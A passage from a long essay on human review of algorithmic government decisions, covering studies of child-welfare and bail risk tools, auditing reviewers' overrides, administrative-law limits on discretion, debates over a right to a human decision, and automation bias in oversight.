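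Meehl's formulas often beat trained experts, even though experts should have an advantage in spotting "broken legs", the unusual facts a formula leaves out. Gavaghan and colleagues cite two explanations from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people make simple decisions too complicated and that they judge similar cases inconsistently. In other words, experts treat too many cases as exceptions.

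Suppose that one case in a hundred contains a real broken leg, which the formula misses, and that the formula is right in 80% of the others. An expert overrides it in the broken-leg case and in five ordinary cases that only look exceptional. She corrects the broken-leg case and, on average, one of the five, but gets the other four wrong. She has removed two errors and added four, so she fails the break-even test even though she spotted the only real exception. She may well remember that success and never learn about the four mistakes.

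### Allegheny's faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to check whether staff notice when a score leaves out facts they can see for themselves. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 based on county records about the children and adults involved. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home was high enough, the system marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

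The fault caused some database searches to return zeros instead of information about a family's past. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to staff. Most of the scores shown were the same or very close, but some were badly wrong.

Staff often compensated for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families who should have had a higher score, but only around 30% of the others. The displayed scores were similar in both groups, so staff must have been using other information. The later results suggest they used it well. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. However, opening a case is another official's judgment and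 doesn't directly measure harm to a child.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Staff were somewhat more likely to override a mandatory investigation mark when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly marked cases, compared with 66% of all marked cases. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff were discounting scores that were too high.

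Staff could correct the tool because they had heard the call and could still open the county's records, which held the right information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well. If an agency replaced the records with a score to save time, its staff would lose the means to notice this kind of fault.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. The study therefore supports keeping people to catch missing or garbled data, but it doesn't show whether they would improve on a score that was working properly. Staff may still have taken the tool into account. Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* Gavaghan and colleagues discuss, reported that Allegheny staff felt tempted to move their own risk estimates towards the model's,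 and the data are compatible with this. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory mark on a correct calculation, up from 58% of equivalent cases before.

### Bail judges who overrode a working tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined how bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode a tool with no known fault. The judges saw a report with risk scores and a recommendation, along with details the tool did not use, such as a full description of the charges and where the defendant lived. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

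A judge may override a recommendation simply because she prefers to release more people, or fewer. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, which raised the selective labels problem again. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could use the results from more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained.

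On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random choices. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Angelova and colleagues infer that the groups differed in how they used information that was available to judges but not to the tool. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that court officers had noted. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more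 importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the better group was small, since 10% of the 62 judges reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi is about six people. The result also seems to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the tool. Part of the difference may be that the Dane County tool was less accurate because it was too harsh. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which removes that kind of disadvantage.

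Angelova and colleagues also cite research from outside the courts. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more about when a guideline doesn't fit.

Together, the Allegheny and bail results suggest that people are better at noticing when a score contradicts the record than at improving a sound prediction with extra details. This is only a likely explanation, because the two studies measured different things in different places. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that giving the reviewer more information is sufficient, and the agency has to find out which information helps.

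### Auditing overrides

An agency that already uses reviewers can find what its system cannot take into account by auditing their past overrides. The audit depends on good notes, so a reviewer should record her reason when she decides, before anyone knows how the case turns out. She should name the fact or standard she relied on, not just write "professional judgment", and say where she found it and whether the software had it. If she departed from the output for reasons of mercy or policy, she should record that separately, because the outcome of the case can't show whether she was right to do so.

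The agency then draws a random sample of overrides and groups them by reason. It also needs a sample of cases where the same fact was present but the reviewer followed the software. Without these cases, the agency might see that many people with an out-of-state address missed court and conclude that the address matters, even though people with local addresses and the same scores missed court just as often.

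Checking the outcome is simplest where there is a right answer. For injury claims, senior officers can decide each case again without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. Predictions take longer to check, and the selective labels problem leaves some outcomes unknown. If a lender assigns applications to staff at random, it can use the more lenient officers' results to fill in some of the missing outcomes, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. A lender could also approve a small random share of borderline applications, though a court could hardly do the same by releasing people it considered dangerous.

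An invented agency might get the following results from a sample of 400 overrides:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Senior officers agreed | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter gives a different injury date from the form | 120 | 108 | Makes the correct date an input |
| The claimant has a rare condition that slows healing | 20 | 17 | Refers every claim that mentions the condition |
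| The delay in seeking treatment was "reasonable" | 80 | 56 | Leaves the question to a person |
| The claim "does not feel right" | 180 | 81 | Stops accepting this as a reason |

The injury date should become an input because it comes up often, staff can record it reliably and its meaning is clear. Once the form has a proper field for it, reviewers no longer need to look for it. Changeable facts can become inputs too. In New Zealand's corrections department, probation staff score such facts by hand using a separate tool.

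Some available data is a poor input. Gavaghan and colleagues report that Durham police paid the data company Experian for profiles of people based on their postcodes. Campaigners objected that the profiles were crude and offensive stereotypes. The profiles also wouldn't solve the problem that Oswald and colleagues described, because a custody officer can't learn from a neighbourhood profile what a particular person did last week.

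The agency should instead refer claims involving the rare condition to an officer. Twenty cases are too few for the software to learn from, but a simple rule can pick them out. The reviewers' true success rate in such cases could be as low as about 62%, but that would still be better than following the software. The agency should check the rule after another year, since a rule that catches too many claims will fill the queue with ordinary ones.

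For "reasonable" delay, the 56 agreements show that two officers reached the same view in 70% of cases, not that the view was right. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The agency should keep this question with a person, but it can make decisions more consistent by collecting examples and having officers discuss the cases they disagreed about. It may also find that part of the standard can be written as a rule. If every officer accepts a delay caused by a hospital's waiting list, for example, the agency can add a question about waiting lists to the form.

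Reviewers who overrode the software based on a feeling corrected 81 errors and added 99. A few of them may have noticed something real, so the agency should ask them what fact they noticed. If they can't name one, the software's answer should stand unless a second officer independently reaches the same conclusion as the reviewer.

Twenty overrides are too few to rank individual reviewers, even though the bail judges differed so much. A reviewer who was right in 12 of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The agency can give her feedback at once, but it would need many more cases before it could fairly limit her authority.

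The audit should also check whether overrides tend to favour or disadvantage the affected person. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the court officers who prepared the judges' reports could recommend an override in certain situations. They did so in about 8% of cases, almost always in favour of detention. New Zealand's corrections department similarly said its staff could override RoC*RoI to deal with people whose criminal records understated their risk. Facts like the accident in *Belcher* count in the person's favour. If staff rarely record such facts, the agency should ask whether they are rare or whether nobody is looking for them.

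### What language models change

Older scoring tools can use a fact only after somebody has turned it into a number or a ticked box. Large language models can read letters, medical reports and case notes directly, so they can also use facts that appear only in prose. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested on Los Angeles debt cases in 2026 read long court filings this way. An agency could use a similar system to find the different injury date in the letter and show the reviewer the sentence it came from.

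Language models may also help with rare facts, because they have learned from a wide range of text and not only from the agency's past cases. A model might connect tetraplegia with a lower risk of violence without having seen an offender with that injury. But the Los Angeles experiment provides little evidence about rare problems, so an agency should test this for itself. It can change one decisive fact in each of several old files and check whether the recommendation changes. It should also change details that ought not to matter, such as an out-of-state address, because a system that reads everything has more irrelevant details to be misled by, as the bail judges did.

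Open standards, such as reasonableness, remain difficult to automate. A language model can readily explain why a delay was reasonable, and it may agree with most officers. That agreement is useful for routine cases, but it does not prove that the officers apply the standard properly. To find the questions that still need a person, an agency could try the method that Tan and colleagues used on conference papers, although it has not been proven for live decisions.

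A model can't take into account a fact that isn't in the file. Few defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases respond, so the file usually contains just the creditor's side. If a debtor paid the bill a year ago and the creditor's papers don't mention it, an assistant that reads every page correctly will still miss the payment, and so will the court attorney who checks the assistant's work. Somebody has to ask the debtor, and asking "Have you already paid any of this debt?" is more likely to bring out the payment than asking "Do you have any comments?"

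## Deciding where human discretion is wanted

An agency may want a person to decide a case even when its software predicts well, because some laws leave officials a choice once the facts are clear. For example, a man may owe a benefits agency money because he overstated his claim. Even if the file shows that he had no excuse, has savings and is dying, the agency must still decide whether to demand the money.

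### What discretion is for

The dying man's case is one for mercy. An official who lets him off has decided that the agency should not insist on everything the law entitles it to. She isn't correcting an error, because his illness doesn't make the debt smaller or the finding against him wrong. Records of past cases could show how often officials have let people off, but she would still have to judge whether they were right.

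Discretion is also useful when a rule applies to a case that nobody foresaw. If a law fines companies for filing their accounts late, and an earthquake closes every office in a city, an official with discretion can cancel the fines that week. No fact is missing here, since everyone knows about the earthquake, but the rule has no exception for it. The legislature can add one afterwards, but someone has to handle the cases that arise before then.

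People may also want a decision from somebody who can answer for it. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, applies long-standing English rules on official power to software. She cites the observation that, until recently, lawyers assumed a human would be responsible for any decision made under powers granted by Parliament. In *Doody*, a case about how long prisoners must serve, the court held that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working". Oswald argues that an official who relies on an algorithm should have to do the same.

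An official can answer for a decision without making it personally. Ministers answer to Parliament for thousands of decisions they never saw. Accountability requires a named person who is responsible for the system and somebody who can give reasons in the individual case, but it does not by itself require a human to decide each case. Showing mercy and handling unforeseen cases are better reasons to have a human decide, because both depend on someone looking at the case.

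### Individual justice

The philosophical argument for discretion starts from individual justice, the idea that each person deserves to be assessed on the merits of their own case. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, contrasts this with consistency, or treating like cases alike. Software is good at consistency because a fixed model gives the same output for the same inputs, but this also means it cannot distinguish between two people whose inputs match. Binns notes that even a model designed to treat similar individuals similarly can be unjust by the standard of individual justice, since it still generalises between people who share features.

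Two debtors may have the same income, the same debt and the same number of missed payments, but one of them missed the payments because she was supporting a sister who had fled a violent husband. The agency could add a field for this, but the software would then treat her like everyone else who supports a relative. Adding more fields would make the groups smaller, but the software would still judge her as a member of a group. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in courts are incompatible with the law's commitment to judging the individual.

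One objection is that officers generalise too. An officer who believes the debtor's story probably does so because she has heard similar stories that turned out to be true. Binns's argument can meet this objection only if using experience to understand a case differs from letting past cases settle it. An officer can ask whether this debtor resembles the others, while a fixed scoring model cannot. Language models make the difference harder to draw because they can write a plausible answer to the officer's question, and it is unclear whether that amounts to judging the case on its merits or only to a very detailed generalisation.

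Individual justice is a stronger argument for letting people ask a human for an exception to a rule than for having a human decide every case. Taken literally, it does require a human in every case, because nobody can know that a case is ordinary before looking at it. But then an officer would have to study the circumstances of every driver who pays a road toll. And someone who gets everything she asked for has little to complain about if software made the decision. Individual justice matters most when a rule goes against somebody, who then needs a real chance to show why it should not apply to her. An agency can give her that chance by letting her put her case to a person who has the power to depart from the rule.

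Binns also points out that under this weaker version, agencies may apply human judgment unevenly. If people get an individual assessment only when they ask for it, those who write good letters or have an adviser will be assessed individually more often. An agency can reduce this problem by asking every debtor about illness and dependants before it enforces a debt, and by sending certain answers to an officer. Exceptions can also hurt other people. If an employer with forty interview places makes an exception for one applicant, another applicant loses a place without a chance to object.

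Adding a human also does not guarantee that anyone will exercise discretion. Crootof and colleagues say policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". For example, a reviewer who can only confirm or correct the calculation of a debt cannot waive it, even if she wants to.

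### Powers an official cannot give away

In common-law countries such as England, Australia and New Zealand, the law may require an agency to preserve discretion even where the agency doesn't want it. An agency may not delegate a statutory power without authority. It also may not "fetter" its discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that an official never considers whether a case deserves a different result.

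According to Oswald, an agency may be fettering its discretion if its staff rely unthinkingly on an algorithm that it built itself. If an outside company developed or runs the algorithm, the agency may have delegated the decision unlawfully. In either case, courts would ask who really made the decision. Oswald cites an English case in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

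An agency can still have a general policy and use a score as part of it. In the English case *British Oxygen*, Lord Reid accepted that an authority may have a policy as long as it does not refuse to listen to someone with something new to say. According to another case Oswald cites, an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". The law therefore seems to require a real possibility of departing from the rule, which is roughly what the weaker version of Binns's argument requires.

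An official also has to apply the legal test, which may differ from what the software was built to predict. In England, a custody officer must release someone after charge unless she has reasonable grounds to believe that detention is necessary, for example to prevent an offence. A forecast of reoffending is relevant, but it doesn't establish whether detention is necessary, because a man with a high score might be safe to release if he agreed to live with his parents in another town.

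Paul Meehl and William Grove objected to this kind of compromise between formula and judgment. If an equation predicts that Jones, a dental school applicant, will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must either admit or reject him. They thought it should follow whichever method predicts better. Oswald finds this hard to dispute as a point about prediction, but she adds that prediction may not be the only consideration. Even if the equation predicted that Jones would do badly, the school might admit him under a policy of taking students from deprived backgrounds, and poor marks later would not prove that decision wrong.

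The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned whether an automated letter can be a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000. The letter said this figure included interest. Mr Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later told him that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest and that he still owed it.

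The Full Court of the Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision to bind the office. Justice Kerr dissented, saying that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to the growing use of automated systems, and that people need to be able to rely on the information such systems give them.

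The majority's rule prevents a faulty template from giving away public money, but it disadvantages the person who received the letter, who could not see whether anyone had thought about his case. The ruling also gives agencies an incentive to leave humans out, because they may then find it easier to disown results they dislike. Kerr's view avoids this, although it would bind an agency to some letters that no official meant to send.

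Parliament can settle the question by authorising automated decisions. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. A recipient can rely on such a decision or appeal against it without proving that a human considered it. European law permits some fully automated decisions if legislation authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. New Zealand's Courts Matters Bill went further for court fines by pairing an automated payment arrangement with review by a person.

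Authorising a computer to make decisions doesn't make a bad calculation lawful. Australia's robodebt scheme unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over fortnights, much as Michigan averaged wages over a quarter. *Artificial Administration in Action* calls the scheme a straightforward example of failing to pay attention to administrative justice. A general power to use computers may also leave it unclear whether a computer can make decisions that require an individual assessment. If a statute says that an official "may waive a debt in special circumstances", a program that recognises only three circumstances could still fetter the official's discretion. Legislators who want to remove that discretion should do so openly, by listing the circumstances in the statute.

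### Prejudice and inconsistency

Discretion also lets officials act on their prejudices. Oswald mentions a 1926 judgment in which the Court of Appeal upheld an authority's dismissal of all its married women teachers, because the authority had not exceeded its discretion over running its schools. Courts do impose some limits. In *Venables*, judges ruled that the Home Secretary had wrongly taken account of public demands and newspaper campaigns when he set the minimum terms that two boys must serve for murder. But a court can correct only the cases that reach it, and a prejudiced official who gives respectable reasons may be hard to catch.

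Even without prejudice, officials can differ greatly in their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme variation between judges, although courts assigned the cases at random. An applicant's chances therefore depended heavily on which judge she got. This variation could be a benefit of individual assessment only if it reflected real differences between applicants, and random assignment makes large differences between the judges' groups of applicants unlikely.

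In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges still had discretion over the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of diversion, which means a sentence other than jail or prison. Those who just received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

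The scores clearly influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not fall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

One reason was leniency towards young defendants. Almost every risk tool gives age a large weight, because young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts, however, have traditionally given young people lighter sentences because they regard them as less to blame. After courts began using the scores, relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up and their sentences rose by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

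Whether this leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence. Judges ignored useful information if the only purpose is to prevent crime, but they used their discretion properly if a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same act. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction errors by counting such leniency as a mistake. They expect the same reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions. This may be a weakness in the bail research described earlier, although the law allowed the judges in that research to consider only risk.

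A score can hide this conflict from the judge. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) presents the hypothetical case of a young woman whom an "evidence-based" tool has labelled high risk. A judge who doesn't know that the woman's youth raised her score may, by relying on the score, count her youth against her when the judge would otherwise count it in her favour. A court could avoid this by showing the judge how much age contributed to the score.

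Judges' incentives matter as well. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences fell overall after its introduction. In interviews, many judges said they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame and so allowed them to be more lenient. If that is right, some of the earlier severity came from fear of criticism rather than the merits of each case.

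The results for race are harder to defend than those for age. Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Black defendants also had higher scores on average, although the tool did not use race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where scores seemed to influence judges most.

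The evidence is mixed on whether racial disparities would shrink if judges had to follow the tool. Simulations in the 2019 version suggested that full compliance might have increased them slightly, but this result was not robust. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that strict compliance would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm made bail decisions instead of a judge. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to about a quarter, or jailing by up to about 42%, and racial disparities would also have fallen.

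These simulations cover different tools, courts and decisions, so an agency can't use either to predict what would happen with its own software. Field evidence is also inconclusive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that tools affect racial disparities, but according to the review, few of the studies were of high quality. In the Dane County trial, where judges kept their discretion, the results did not differ by race.

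Taking discretion from officers also moves it to the designers, who must decide whether to count age, which outcome to predict and how high a score is too high. They make each choice once, in advance, and it applies to everybody. A bad choice is therefore easier to find and correct than the habits of sixty judges, but it affects every case until somebody corrects it.

### The dispute over a right to a human decision

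Some lawmakers have tried to protect human judgment with a general right. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. American courts have been more cautious. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a risk score, but said it could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community.

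The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argued in 2020 that no general right of this kind is justified. He considered four arguments for one:

- human decisions may be more accurate across the population;
- people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in hearing reasons;
- a machine's decision may be insufficiently reasoned or individual;
- automation may harm people other than the person whose case it decides.

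Huq thinks that each argument has some force in some settings but that none supports a right that covers every setting. On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, which gave in to residents' pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

Huq also disputes the argument from dignity, which rests on the common assumption that a human decision shows more respect. He points out that it may mean a powerful stranger examines your failings, perhaps hurriedly and perhaps with dislike. Someone applying for welfare might find a machine less humiliating. He suggests that the demand for human review may in some cases be little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations may not share.

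Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court and covering due process, privacy and equality. He argues that a person affected by a flawed tool should get a better tool, because human review may also be unreliable. But calibration describes how a system performs over many cases. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 claims a 90% probability of fraud, about 100 of those claimants are honest, and none of them can show that the system is badly calibrated.

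Huq's introduction gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A better system might have spared many people like her, but once the check had wrongly flagged her, she needed somebody to correct the mistake.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument and sums up the alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He notes that people already like some automated services. For example, eBay customers who have used its automated dispute system are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine's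 decision, at least where human officials give cases only cursory attention or take years to decide them.

A right to a better decision is attractive where everyone agrees what "better" means. Most people would prefer the more accurate method of finding lead pipes. But people who disagree about whether to forgive the dying man's debt will also disagree about which system handles such debts better, so the right gives a court little to enforce. According to Coglianese, Huq accepts that machines may be worse than people at making fundamental value choices. Customers in the eBay example can also shop elsewhere if they dislike the system, but a debtor cannot choose another tax office.

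*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) disputes the premise that machines must be an improvement because human judgment is so poor. It argues that machines decide fundamentally differently from people, often keep the biases they were supposed to remove, and rely too much on quantifiable information. Decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. Some human traits that cause problems also have virtues. The Virginia judges' leniency may be an example, because the freedom that let them spare a teenager also let them favour white defendants.

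Defenders of automation can reply that Solove and Matsumi must compare software with the officials an agency actually has. A tired officer with four minutes per file may give moral considerations no more weight than they would have in a formula. Solove and Matsumi also say that humans often review algorithmic output badly. Their argument is therefore a better reason to give certain decisions to people from the start, with enough time to make them properly, than to add a reviewer to an automated system.

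Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, shares their doubts about human oversight but not their conclusion. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he argues that Article 22 covers too many fields with a single rule. Courts and data protection authorities have disagreed about when a decision is "solely" automated, and even whether the article gives individuals a right or bans a practice. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he considers aims ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts".

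Adams-Prassl would protect human agency in other ways. People could help shape a system before an organisation uses it, challenge individual decisions afterwards and regularly review the system's effects as a whole. He calls these humans "before", "after" and "above" the loop, although those who can change a decision after a challenge are in the loop in the sense used here. He would also allow bans on automating particular decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive already does this by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform.

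Specific rules are easier to apply, but legislators have to write them one by one, and may not address a new use of software until it has already harmed people. A general right can protect people in the meantime, even if its scope is unclear. Confusion among courts may also be a reason to redraft Article 22 instead of giving up on it. People who shape or audit a system cannot show mercy to a particular debtor, because they have no power over her case. Adams-Prassl's proposal keeps a person with that power for those who bring a challenge.

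None of these writers shows that every significant decision needs a human, and they disagree less than their titles suggest. Huq's case is strongest for decisions with a measurable right answer, while Solove and Matsumi's is strongest for decisions that involve moral judgment. Sorting decisions by type is therefore more useful than choosing a side.

### Keeping, confining or removing discretion

*Keeping* discretion means that a person decides each case, with software at most supporting the decision. *Confining* it means that rules or software settle ordinary cases, but a person may depart from them on stated grounds. *Removing* it means that the rule applies to everyone, with only the exceptions it contains. The table applies five questions to three decisions, assuming fairly typical laws.

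| Question | Parking fine | Hardship waiver | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law leave a choice once the facts are clear? | Only whether to cancel | Yes | Yes, within a legal test |
| Could a written rule cover nearly all deserving exceptions? | Yes | Only the common ones | No |
| Would fair officials often differ, for reasons they could defend in public? | Rarely | Often | Often |
| How much could the wrong choice cost? | A small sum | Rent or food | Years of liberty, or a new victim |
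| Could favouritism go unnoticed? | Easily | Easily | Less easily, if the board gives full reasons |
| What to do with discretion | Remove most of it | Confine it | Keep it |

A parking fine needs little discretion. If a car stayed an hour too long and the law fixes the penalty, software can issue the fine. The council should write down the usual exceptions, such as a breakdown or a medical emergency, and apply them to everyone who can prove one. Otherwise an official could cancel her friends' fines. Drivers still need a way to report that a camera misread the number plate, but correcting that error requires no discretion.

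The council might not be free to go further. If a statute says that it "may" cancel a fine, the principle in *British Oxygen* prevents it from refusing to listen to a driver whose case is not on the list, and only the legislature can remove the power. The council can, however, leave such requests to one or two officers and publish how many they grant and why.

An agency with the necessary legal authority could let software grant a hardship waiver to every debtor whose income is below a published limit. Those debtors get what they want and are treated alike under the same rule. An officer should decide the other cases, including every refusal, because no list will contain all the circumstances that might justify a waiver. The agency should publish the main factors and require the officer to say which ones she relied on. From time to time, it should give two officers the same anonymised file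 and check whether waivers differ between ethnic groups in similar circumstances. If officers keep granting waivers for the same reason, the agency can turn that reason into a rule.

A person should decide every parole case, although mercy is a weaker reason for this than in sentencing. The court has already considered how much the prisoner was to blame, and the parole board is usually concerned with danger to the public. A good forecast is therefore valuable, and Pennsylvania's parole board has used a machine-learning forecast. But the law gives the decision to the board, and the legal test may require it to consider whether a release plan or supervision would reduce the danger. The prisoner and the victim also have a strong claim to reasons from people who can answer for the result.

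Keeping discretion gives a parole board more work. After an English board decided to release the rapist John Worboys, a court said the board should have sought more information about the circumstances of his offending. A board that has a risk score has the same duty to seek information beyond the score. Its members should know that the score describes how a group of similar people behaved. They should also agree in advance how to treat factors such as youth, so that a prisoner's chances of release do not depend on which members hear the case.

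## Making sure the reviewer actually decides

Giving parole decisions to a board achieves little if the members sign whatever the software recommends. Similarly, a reviewer who is there to catch errors will catch none if she approves every output. People tend to start working this way when they supervise software that is usually right, even though agencies rarely order them to.

### Why people stop checking

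Gavaghan and colleagues distinguish complacency from automation bias. An operator becomes complacent when she assumes the system is working and stops monitoring it. She shows automation bias when she trusts the system so much that she ignores other evidence, even what she can see for herself. For example, a claims officer who approves a refusal without opening the file is complacent. She shows automation bias if she opens the file, finds a doctor's letter that contradicts the software, and assumes the doctor is mistaken.

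Both problems grow as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 claims a day. If the software is wrong in 10% of them, she sees about five errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If it is wrong in 0.1%, she sees about one error a month. She gets little practice at spotting errors, and after weeks of correct outputs she expects the next one to be correct too. Software that is obviously bad doesn't have this effect, because nobody trusts it.

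In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the same operator to check that it is doing the job well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, quotes her conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

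Expertise offers only limited protection against automation bias. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate. Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. He adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

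But people do not always defer. The bail judges in earlier sections often disagreed with their tools, and many did so badly. Judges may defer less than monitors because they regard the decision as their own, while monitors regard it as the machine's. An agency therefore cannot assume that its reviewers trust the software too much. They may trust it too little, or in the wrong cases.

### Giving people a separate part of the task

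If people are bad at monitoring dependable software, one answer is to avoid relying on them to do it. Gavaghan and colleagues report that a growing number of specialists would keep decision tools out of most high-stakes work unless the tools are significantly "better than human". Complacency matters less when the tools are that accurate. For example, if officers alone are right in 90% of cases and the software is right in 99%, claimants still get the right decision 99% of the time when an officer approves everything the software recommends.

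John Zerilli and his co-authors developed this idea in 2019. They proposed dividing the task so that software alone handles the parts it does almost perfectly and people do the rest. People could not interfere with the automated parts and often would not see the results. An automatic gearbox works roughly like this, since the driver steers and never checks the choice of gear. Where both people and software can do a job, control can pass back and forth, as it does when a driver switches off cruise control.

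Zerilli and his co-authors' example from government is ACC's system for accident claims, which leaves only the complicated ones to staff. The officers do ordinary casework instead of watching thousands of correct approvals, which keeps their attention and skills in use. The researchers found many of the virtues of their approach in this system, but they relied on public information about how it works, which can't show how often its approvals are right.

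The arrangement works only if the automated part is as good as the agency believes. An officer who never sees the automated approvals can't notice errors in them, so the agency relies on the random audits described earlier to find those errors.

Some tasks are also hard to divide. A parole board can't decide whether to release a prisoner without considering how dangerous he is, so it will see the risk score, which may sway its judgment. Gavaghan and colleagues accept that an imperfect tool may be useful if it does something people cannot, such as finding patterns in a very large database. But they urge great caution, because complacency may return as the tool improves. They cite a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., that was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had long assumed that someone had rigorously validated it.

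### Green's case against oversight policies

Most governments require human oversight without making sure it works. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 documents (laws, bills, guidance and papers about American risk tools) that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

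Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Officials already have discretion in most high-stakes settings, and they often use it in ways that make results worse. The documents that called for meaningful input did not define it precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green found little evidence that these conditions improve decisions or that agencies can meet them.

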